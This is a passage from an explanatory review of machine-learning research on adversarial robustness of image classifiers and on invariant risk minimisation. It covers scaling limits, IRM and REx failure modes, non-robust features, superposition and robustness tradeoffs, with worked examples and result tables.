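N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A is 6.69. B and E depend on the FID, and for perfect images they are 9.89 and 0.48. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under PGD:

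accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

The formula gives a loss of about 0.70 for their record network, which has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images (some repeated) with an FID of about 1.65. That loss converts to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the 73.71% they measured under AutoAttack.

Returns diminish quickly because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Enlarging the network or dataset does not reduce E. With perfect images, E alone limits accuracy to 89.8%. With an FID of 1.65, E rises to 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%.

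The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between network size and data. Earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network, with the same training computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting near 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for their record, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Under the fitted formula, the network would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of 32-by-32 images.

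The ceiling is much less certain than the diminishing returns. The formula includes a constant E because the researchers chose that form, and none of their networks came close to 90%. A more complicated formula put E at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. A plain power law has no ceiling, and for one of the generators it predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the main formula's minimum of 0.56. Wu and colleagues' transformer also beat the record with fewer distinct images of slightly lower quality, so the constants probably depend on the architecture.

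### Attacked images that fool people

The best evidence for a ceiling comes from how people label attacked images. AutoAttack made Bartoldson and colleagues' record network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid.

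In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. More than a quarter of the network's errors therefore seem to occur because the test counts only the original label as correct, even after the picture has changed. A perturbation of 8/255 rarely changes what people see when the attack is on an ordinary network. A robust network relies on features closer to those people use, so an attack has to alter those features to succeed.

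The people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images. Assuming they would get all the others right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. When the invalid images are excluded, the network scores 79.49% and the people 96.46%, so the network still makes many errors that people don't.

The close match between 90.46% and the ceiling may be partly luck. Three raters from one research group are a very small sample, and they misclassified some of the clean images, which are only 32 pixels wide. The attack targeted the network, so one designed to fool people might lower the raters' score further. The finding that some attacked images are invalid is more certain than the exact percentage. Such images also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in training could make a horse look like a dog while the loss was still computed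 with the label "horse".

### Scale without adversarial training

Large vision models are trained on far more images than any of these networks, but most are trained without adversarial examples. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They visibly altered ImageNet pictures, for instance by overlaying geometric patterns, pasting in objects or adding blur, and measured how often a correct answer became wrong.

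On average, ten times as much training data lowered the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points, which would amount to only about 13 points over the whole range of dataset sizes. Ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so neither figure isolates one cause. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data from the web barely matched it.

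These rates aren't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255. The alterations had no size limit, but they didn't use the model's gradients, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of robustness to PGD. Carmon and colleagues' network had 0% robust accuracy after ordinary training on an eleven-fold larger dataset, which is better evidence of what data alone can do against a white-box attacker.

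## What does invariant risk minimisation do, and when does it fail?

More data from the same source can't correct a misleading correlation, because the new data contain it too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network learns to recognise grass and sand, so it misclassifies a cow on a beach. Core features, such as the animal's shape, determine the label, while spurious features, such as the background, only happen to correlate with it.

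Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to use features whose link to the label is the same in every training environment, with the aim of making it accurate in a new one. An environment is a source or condition under which data for the task were collected. For example, cows might stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and in 90% of another's. The link between grass and cows differs between the two countries, while the link between shape and cows stays the same. Ordinary training hides this difference by pooling the photographs, whereas IRM keeps each country's photographs separate.

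### The two-level problem

IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the problem is

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments

subject to: in every environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

ERM solves only the first line. The constraint adds a second level of optimisation, because checking a candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires inputs with the same features to have the same average label in every environment where they occur.

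Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a small regression. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The environments differ only in σ². The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), since X₂ has variance 2σ² + 1 and 2σ² of that comes from Y. For environments with variances of 1 and 4 (the paper uses 10 and 20), the best coefficients are:

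| Features used | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

Only X₁ has the same best coefficient in both environments, so only X₁ satisfies the constraint (apart from using no features at all).

This choice leads to much higher error on the training data. Using X₁ alone gives mean squared errors of 1 and 4 in the two environments, while ERM on the pooled data predicts 0.29·X₁ + 0.71·X₂ and has errors of 0.59 and 0.84. Using X₁ alone is better when something breaks the link between Y and X₂. If a new environment fixes X₂ at 100, the pooled model's predictions jump to around 71 while Y stays near zero, and the predictor that uses only X₁ is unaffected. Minimising the loss in the worst training environment doesn't prevent this failure, because it gives X₂ even more weight, 0.8.

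### The practical penalty

The two-level problem is too hard to solve for a deep network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, grows very large as Φ gets close to discarding X₂, even though Φ should discard it. This happens because when Φ shrinks X₂ to almost nothing, the best classifier multiplies it by a huge number to compensate.

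Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and lets Φ output the prediction itself:

minimise the sum over environments of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If it is zero in every environment, the dummy classifier w = 1 is the best multiplier for all of them.

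In the regression, the predictor 0.67·X₂ has a derivative of zero when σ² is 1. When σ² is 4, the derivative is −2.67, because larger predictions would fit better, and this adds 7.1 to the penalty. The only linear predictors with zero penalty are X₁ and the predictor that always outputs zero, which has twice the loss of X₁. The pooled model has a total loss of 1.43 and a penalty of 0.75, while X₁ has a total loss of 5, so X₁ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled model only if the penalty weight λ is above about 4.8.

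### Coloured MNIST

The standard test of IRM is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits as follows:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip a random 25% of the labels, so that nobody can predict more than 75% of them from the digit's shape.
3. Colour each digit red or green to match its label, but use the wrong colour 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other.
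4. In the test environment, use the wrong colour 90% of the time.

Colour is the better guide in training and a very bad one at test time.

| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM comes within about six points of a network that never sees the colours. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM settings behind this result were selected by test accuracy in a random search, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. When they drew settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. However, when they chose the IRMv1 network by its training objective, its test loss was higher than that of always outputting zero.

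### Risk extrapolation

Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed soon after IRM, is simpler because it compares the losses themselves. Its most common form is

loss = sum of R_e + β · variance of R_e across environments

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) explains the reasoning behind REx. If an environment is a mixture of two others, its loss is the same mixture of their losses. REx allows negative weights, which gives the loss in environments more extreme than any in the training data. On Coloured MNIST, eight times the loss at 20% wrong colours minus seven times the loss at 10% equals the loss at 90%. A classifier that uses only colour has training error rates of 20% and 10%, which extrapolate to 90%, while one that uses only shape has an error rate of 25% in all three environments. A second form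 of REx minimises the worst loss over a range of such mixtures.

Equal losses across environments are a stricter requirement than IRM's, and sometimes the wrong one. In the regression, the correct predictor X₁ has a loss of 1 in one environment and 4 in the second, because Y is noisier in the second. Predicting Y with X₂ itself gives a loss of 1 in both. A strong REx penalty would therefore favour the spurious feature X₂, while IRMv1 penalises it.

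### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the core features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while the average values of the spurious features change. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the correct predictor is the best solution to the IRM problem only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features also satisfies IRM's invariance condition.

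Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1. For the label +1, they average 0.9 and 0.3 in the first environment, and 0.3 and 0.9 in the second. For the label −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's link to the label varies, but their sum averages 1.2 for the label +1 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum is right 80% of the time and satisfies the IRM constraint. In a new environment where the averages for +1 are −0.9 and −0.3, it is right only 20% of the time. If there were a third training environment where both features averaged 0.3 for +1, neither the sum nor any other combination of the two features would satisfy the constraint in all three.

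Coloured MNIST meets this requirement because it has two training environments and only one spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than environments.

IRM has a further problem with non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features near the training data and all features everywhere else. With many spurious features, almost every training example falls in the region where the predictor uses only core features, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. But in a test environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM, and if the correlations reverse, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

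This proves that the IRMv1 objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap. The Coloured MNIST test environment contains the same kinds of digits in the same two colours, only in different proportions, so there is no distant region for the construction to use.

### Inferring the environments

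Many datasets have no environment labels, or have labels unrelated to the spurious feature. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, therefore divide the data automatically. They first train an ordinary model, then hold it fixed and assign the training examples to two environments to maximise its IRMv1 penalty. If the model relies on colour, this puts the examples whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Finally, they train a new model on the inferred environments with an invariant-learning method.

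On Coloured MNIST, IRM with the inferred environments reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% with the original environments, which differ much less sharply. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. In detecting toxic online comments, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. The last two results are evidence for the inferred environments more than for IRM, because their final step used GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group.

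The method depends on the first model relying on the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise on Coloured MNIST below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so ERM learned shape. The inferred environments then made shape look unstable, and the method failed where ERM did well. The method also produces only two environments, so it can make them more informative but can't supply the large number that Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires.

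### Predictors that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding more environments doesn't fix. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two inputs, the digit group and the colour, and coded each input and the label as +1 or −1. In their example, the digit group differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour differs from the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table shows the outputs when the digit group is +1. The losses are half the mean squared error.

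| Objective | Output if the colour agrees | Output if it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| True IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, even though its penalty is exactly zero. When the digit and colour disagree, the model outputs 0.29, which is too low in both training environments, where the average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. When they agree, it outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high, because the average labels are 0.95 and 0.93. The penalty measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the loss. A smaller multiplier would improve the outputs that are too high and worsen those that are too low, and the two effects cancel. Adding any number of environments in which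 the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time leaves the solution unchanged.

All three predictors follow the digit whenever the two inputs disagree, so this failure makes IRMv1 badly calibrated without lowering its accuracy. The failure was also milder in real training. With the network that Arjovsky and colleagues used, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

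Making λ very large also makes the method too sensitive to sampling noise. In a finite sample, measured correlations always differ a little between environments, even for core features. In one example with three environments, changes of half a percentage point or less in the error rates left the zero predictor as the only exact solution. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to remove colour but weak enough to tolerate sampling noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

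Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, responded with BLOC-IRM, a variant that replaces the dummy classifier with a real one. It updates a separate classifier for each environment, averages them, and penalises the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the average. They report that it did better than earlier methods in Kamath and colleagues' failure cases. It can't be a complete fix if the classifier is linear, because Kamath and colleagues proved that a linear classifier of any size allows exactly the same predictors as a single multiplier.

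### Large networks can satisfy the penalty by memorising

The IRMv1 penalty is meant to detect features that predict the label better in one environment than in another. But a large network can fit every training example, which makes the penalty negligible in every environment, whichever features the network uses. For example, if the network scores the correct class 10 above the other, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005 and its derivative with respect to w is about −0.0005. The penalty is the square of that derivative, so it is close to zero. More generally, Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the training loss is at most δ, the penalty is at most a constant times δ.

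Experiments show the same weakness. On Coloured MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every IRM method lost accuracy when the network's hidden layers were wider than the usual 390 units. Among the least affected were a Bayesian variant and one that prunes weights, both of which limit the network's capacity to overfit. When Yoshida and Slavakis trained a ResNet-18 with IRMv1, the penalty approached zero late in training, but test accuracy was lower than with their own method.

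That method changes the penalty in two ways. It squares the derivative for each example before averaging, so positive and negative derivatives can no longer cancel. It then applies the idea behind REx to these penalties, either by adding their variance across environments or by minimising the worst extrapolated mixture. The test accuracies were:

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Coloured Fashion-MNIST | PACS | VLCS |
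|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| With variance added | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| With worst mixture | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |

Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The variance version improves on IRMv1 by 3.4 points on Coloured MNIST, but it makes little difference on the other three datasets and stays below ERM on PACS.

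In a version of the regression problem with ten inputs, extrapolating to the worst mixture reduced the error in the core coefficients by 55% when the two training environments differed most and 72% when they were closer together, but only 29% when they were most alike. The theoretical weakness remains, however, because a network that fits every example with high confidence has a tiny derivative on each one, so squaring the derivatives before averaging them makes no difference. The new penalty is also above zero for the correct predictor when labels are noisy. In the earlier regression, it would be 4 for X₁ in one environment and 64 in the other.

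### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

The strongest evidence against IRM came from DomainBed, a benchmark published in 2020 by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors. They compared methods on several image datasets and chose every method's settings by the same careful procedure. According to Creager and colleagues, neither IRM nor any other invariant-learning method consistently beat ERM in new environments.

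Zhang and colleagues replied that researchers had been training and testing IRM badly. Most had followed the original code, which computes each update on all 50,000 Coloured MNIST images. Using batches of about 1,000 images instead raised the average accuracy of seven IRM methods from 67.0% to 68.4%, probably because the randomness of smaller batches helps training escape poor solutions.

They also tested each network in 19 environments, with the share of wrong colours running from 5% to 95%. The usual single test at 90% had been misleading, because a method called IRM-Game ranked above IRMv1 at 90% but below it when fewer than 40% of the colours were wrong. With small batches, the gap between IRMv1's best and worst environments was 2.0 points, compared with 90.7 for ERM.

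The corrected procedure gave these average accuracies on other datasets:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ERM | IRMv1 | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects | Colour, added artificially | 41.1% | 64.4% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR images paired with digits | Digit, added artificially | 40.4% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CelebA, smiling or not | Hair colour | 72.4% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | Surroundings | 63.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
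| PACS | Texture | 70.0% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

IRM beats ERM by more than 20 points when researchers add a strong shortcut and reverse it. On the last three datasets, the best IRM method gains a point or less, and IRMv1 scores below ERM on two of them. DomainBed's conclusion therefore mostly holds even with better training and evaluation.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offers a good explanation for this pattern. When only the mix of inputs changes between environments, and any given input keeps the same label, ERM and IRM lead to the same predictor with unlimited data and need similar numbers of examples to get there. IRM has an advantage when the label causes a spurious feature, as in Coloured MNIST, or when something hidden influences both. In those cases, ERM stays biased however much data it has. PACS probably belongs mostly with the environments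 where only the inputs change, since people label both a sketch and a photograph of a dog as "dog". The paper's experiments fit this account. IRM was far better than ERM on three versions of Coloured MNIST with label-driven or hidden causes, and neither was clearly better on a fourth where only the inputs shifted.

### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether IRMv1's performance depends on how a shortcut arises. They created shortcuts in three text datasets in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and selecting examples in a biased way. Each shortcut was somewhat stronger in one training environment than in the other, and was reversed in the test environment. Each table cell gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRMv1.

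| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Biased selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRMv1 did better in all nine settings, by 7 to 58 points, but was 2 to 12 points less accurate on data like the training data. It reduces to ERM when the training environments don't differ, but even a small difference between them helped, and larger differences usually helped more.

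Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the correlation between gender and profession in a collection of short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation for the test. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions that are hard to tell apart, such as physician and nurse, because a classifier is more likely to rely on gender to separate them.

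These results are much better than earlier ones on text, and the experimental design explains a good deal of the difference. Grunenwald and colleagues built every pair of environments so that the shortcut varied between them, while earlier studies that used naturally occurring groups, such as genres of writing, found little benefit. Grunenwald and colleagues also froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on its 768 outputs, with tens of thousands of examples in the main datasets. A model that small can't memorise its training data, so the experiments avoid the failure that affects large networks.

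IRMv1 did less well when the shortcut carried real meaning. In film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues linked Morgan Freeman's name to praise and Adam Sandler's to criticism. When the name was misleading, a strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1%, but on unaltered reviews it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty gave the best overall test accuracy, 74.5% against ERM's 73.9%, but left the classifier nearly as sensitive to the names as before.

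## Does removing spurious correlations remove what an adversary exploits?

A network that recognises cows by the grass around them fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If adversarial attacks succeed because of the same reliance on spurious features, removing those features should protect the network, and IRM would be a defence. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) dispute this view in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, but describe it as the prevailing one among the few papers that consider both problems.

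In the causal version of the argument, a faint perturbation can't change core features such as an animal's shape, so the attack must work by manipulating spurious ones. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) similarly traces both kinds of failure to networks that don't learn the essential causal associations.

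### Useful features that people can't see

The best experimental support comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, and f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature can pass two tests:

useful: average of y·f(x) is above 0

robustly useful: average of [ min y·f(x + δ), over all allowed δ ] is above 0

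A **non-robust** feature predicts the label on unperturbed inputs but not under attack. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues built, the many weak features are non-robust because the attacker can reverse their link to the label. The strong feature still predicts the label under attack.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

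1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a target class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Put the perturbed image into the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule under which, for example, the target for every dog is "cat". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

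| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. A perturbation towards "cat" might add faint visible cat features, and Gabriel Goh's follow-up found that a network can gain a little accuracy from these when the targets are random. But under the fixed rule, a network that learned visible shapes would call every dog a cat and score close to zero on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to real cats.

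In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the opposite. For each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. The altered image keeps the features that the robust network uses, while the random starting point makes all other features uninformative. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good clean accuracy and some robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to make the alterations instead, the network trained on the resulting images had almost no robustness.

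Non-robust features would also explain why perturbations transfer between models, since two networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule set, and those that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by another network's adversarial examples.

Some attacks don't fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) retested the second experiment with a stronger attack. At an l-infinity limit of 4/255, ordinary training on that experiment's altered CIFAR-10 images gave 14.35% accuracy under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. This is better than no defence but far below adversarial training, so cleaning the data removes only part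 of the weakness.

Li and colleagues then gave images with only non-robust features to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They compared four training methods on CIFAR-10, including ordinary supervised training. In the worst case, the non-robust images gave 31% of the accuracy that natural images gave with the same method, while the robust images gave 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

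However, IRM targets a different kind of shortcut, one whose link to the label changes between data sources. Li and colleagues varied the training method and kept the source fixed. Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features predict the labels of new images from the same source, so IRM should reject them only if that link changes in another source. For some of these features, the link may well change between cameras or countries, but neither experiment tested this.

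### Features that share directions inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the weakness inside the network instead of in the data. A network can store each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. If most features are absent from any given image, it can store more features than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so each active feature slightly activates others.

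Suppose the direction for "cat's ear" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for each of 50 other features. In an ordinary image, two of those features are active at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading for ears, and the network has learned to ignore readings below 0.3. An attacker who raises all 50 features by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading, so the network detects an ear that isn't there. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear cat-and-dog classifier, with unrelated features in place of pixels. This overlap would also explain why perturbations look like noise.

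The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which the vulnerability of small networks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis trained similar networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them per unit, and vulnerability rose closely with this number (a correlation of 0.99 for one type of attack). Adversarial training reduced the number stored, and one adversarially trained network had about half as much overlap between features as its ordinarily trained counterpart.

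The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks with different levels of robustness, using sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activations into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which suggests that their features overlap less. In the last stage of one network, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, treats this claim as a broader interpretation from a workshop-track preprint, which seems appropriately cautious.

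*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower claim with better controls. In its artificial task, a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes had no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Networks with fewer hidden dimensions did have them, and PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and 5% of the time when it didn't.

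They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. With two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack on one class would affect the others, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one per class, the correlation was 0.16. A wide last layer doesn't rule out the effect, because a network may use only a few of its dimensions. In transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation (from 29 to 6), and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that vulnerability requires it.

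Huang and colleagues applied Gorton and Lewis's framework to adversarially trained networks. Training them on generated images and training them to imitate a diffusion model's features each made the networks' own features easier to separate, as the superposition account would predict.

If this account is even partly right, IRM addresses the wrong problem. A network without spurious features would have fewer features to store, which might reduce the overlap a little, but nothing in the IRM objective prevents the remaining features from overlapping.

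### A stable feature can still be fragile

The argument for invariance as a defence has a gap, whichever explanation is right. Invariance restricts which features a network uses, but an attacker exploits how sharply the output responds to small changes in the input. A feature can have the same relationship to the label in every environment and still be easy to perturb.

Tsipras and colleagues' task shows this if we add a colour that matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The strong feature and the 100 weak ones each have the same relationship to the label in both environments, so IRM should discard the colour and keep the weak features. Even when IRM works as intended, an attacker can still reverse the weak features and make the classifier wrong almost every time.

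On Coloured MNIST, the best IRM can do is produce a network that ignores colour, much like one trained on greyscale digits. Szegedy and colleagues attacked ordinary networks trained on greyscale digits and reduced their accuracy to 0%. A direct attack should fool an IRM-trained network about as easily, unless the IRM penalty also makes the network smoother.

Colour, the spurious feature that IRM removes from Coloured MNIST, is hard to attack. Turning a red digit green means changing many pixels by most of their range, far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow. A network could therefore use colour to make very robust predictions, as long as colour stays correlated with the label.

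Some features are both spurious and fragile, such as a faint pattern left by one hospital's scanner. Removing them would leave an attacker fewer features to exploit. But the attacker can still use any fragile features that remain, and IRM cannot distinguish fragile features from robust ones.

### How adversarial training can favour spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues found that the two goals can conflict. They studied a linear model that predicts a number Y from inputs x with weights θ. For each example, the attacker can raise the squared error to

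( |Y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖* )²

Here ‖θ‖* is the l2 norm of the weights if the attacker has an l2 budget, and the l1 norm if the budget is l-infinity. For normally distributed data, with σ² as the average squared error without an attack, the average becomes

adversarial loss = σ² + 1.6 · ε · σ · ‖θ‖* + ε² · ‖θ‖*²

(1.6 is 2√(2/π), rounded.) The first term favours accurate weights. The other two also reward small weights, whichever features they belong to.

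Suppose there is one core feature X₁ and one spurious feature X₂, both with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Y is X₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) lowers their l2 norm from 1 to 0.71, which cuts an l2 attacker's effect by 29%. The l1 norm stays at 1, so an l-infinity attacker loses nothing. With ε at 0.5, the average squared errors are:

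| Weights on X₁ and X₂ | No attack | No attack, correlation gone | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 and 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Against an l2 attacker, both models that use the spurious feature do better than the one that doesn't. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game. If the model uses only X₁, the attacker uses the whole budget on X₁, which leaves the information in X₂ intact and therefore valuable. An l-infinity attacker can change both features as much as it could change either one alone, so spreading the weight across them doesn't help.

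The l-infinity result depends on the scale of X₂. If X₂ were three times as large, a weight of 0.17 would have the same effect as 0.5 does now. The l1 norm in the last row would then fall to 0.67 and the loss under an l-infinity attack to 0.30, below the core-only model's 0.34. Using a spurious feature that is large compared with the perturbation budget, such as a whole background, can therefore lower the loss under attack in either norm.

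Even without X₂, invariance and robustness lead to different weights on X₁. IRM requires a weight of exactly 1, because that weight gives the best predictor in every environment, but a model that uses only X₁ has the lowest adversarial loss at a weight of about 0.93.

### Twenty networks and five datasets

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarially trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with ordinarily trained versions of both. The 20 adversarially trained networks were trained on ImageNet with l2 or l-infinity attacks, at five perturbation budgets each.

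- **ImageNet-9** allows researchers to swap an object's background for one from the same class or from a random class. The accuracy lost by going from same-class to random backgrounds was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten l2-trained networks, but in only five of the ten l-infinity ones. For the ResNet-50 with the largest l2 budget, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.
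- On **Waterbirds**, they trained a new final layer on top of each frozen network. The gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one grew for all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity ones.
- **ObjectNet** contains household objects photographed in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds and angles. The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy there than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. On ImageNet-C, a comparison set where noise and blur affect object and background alike, they showed no such extra loss.
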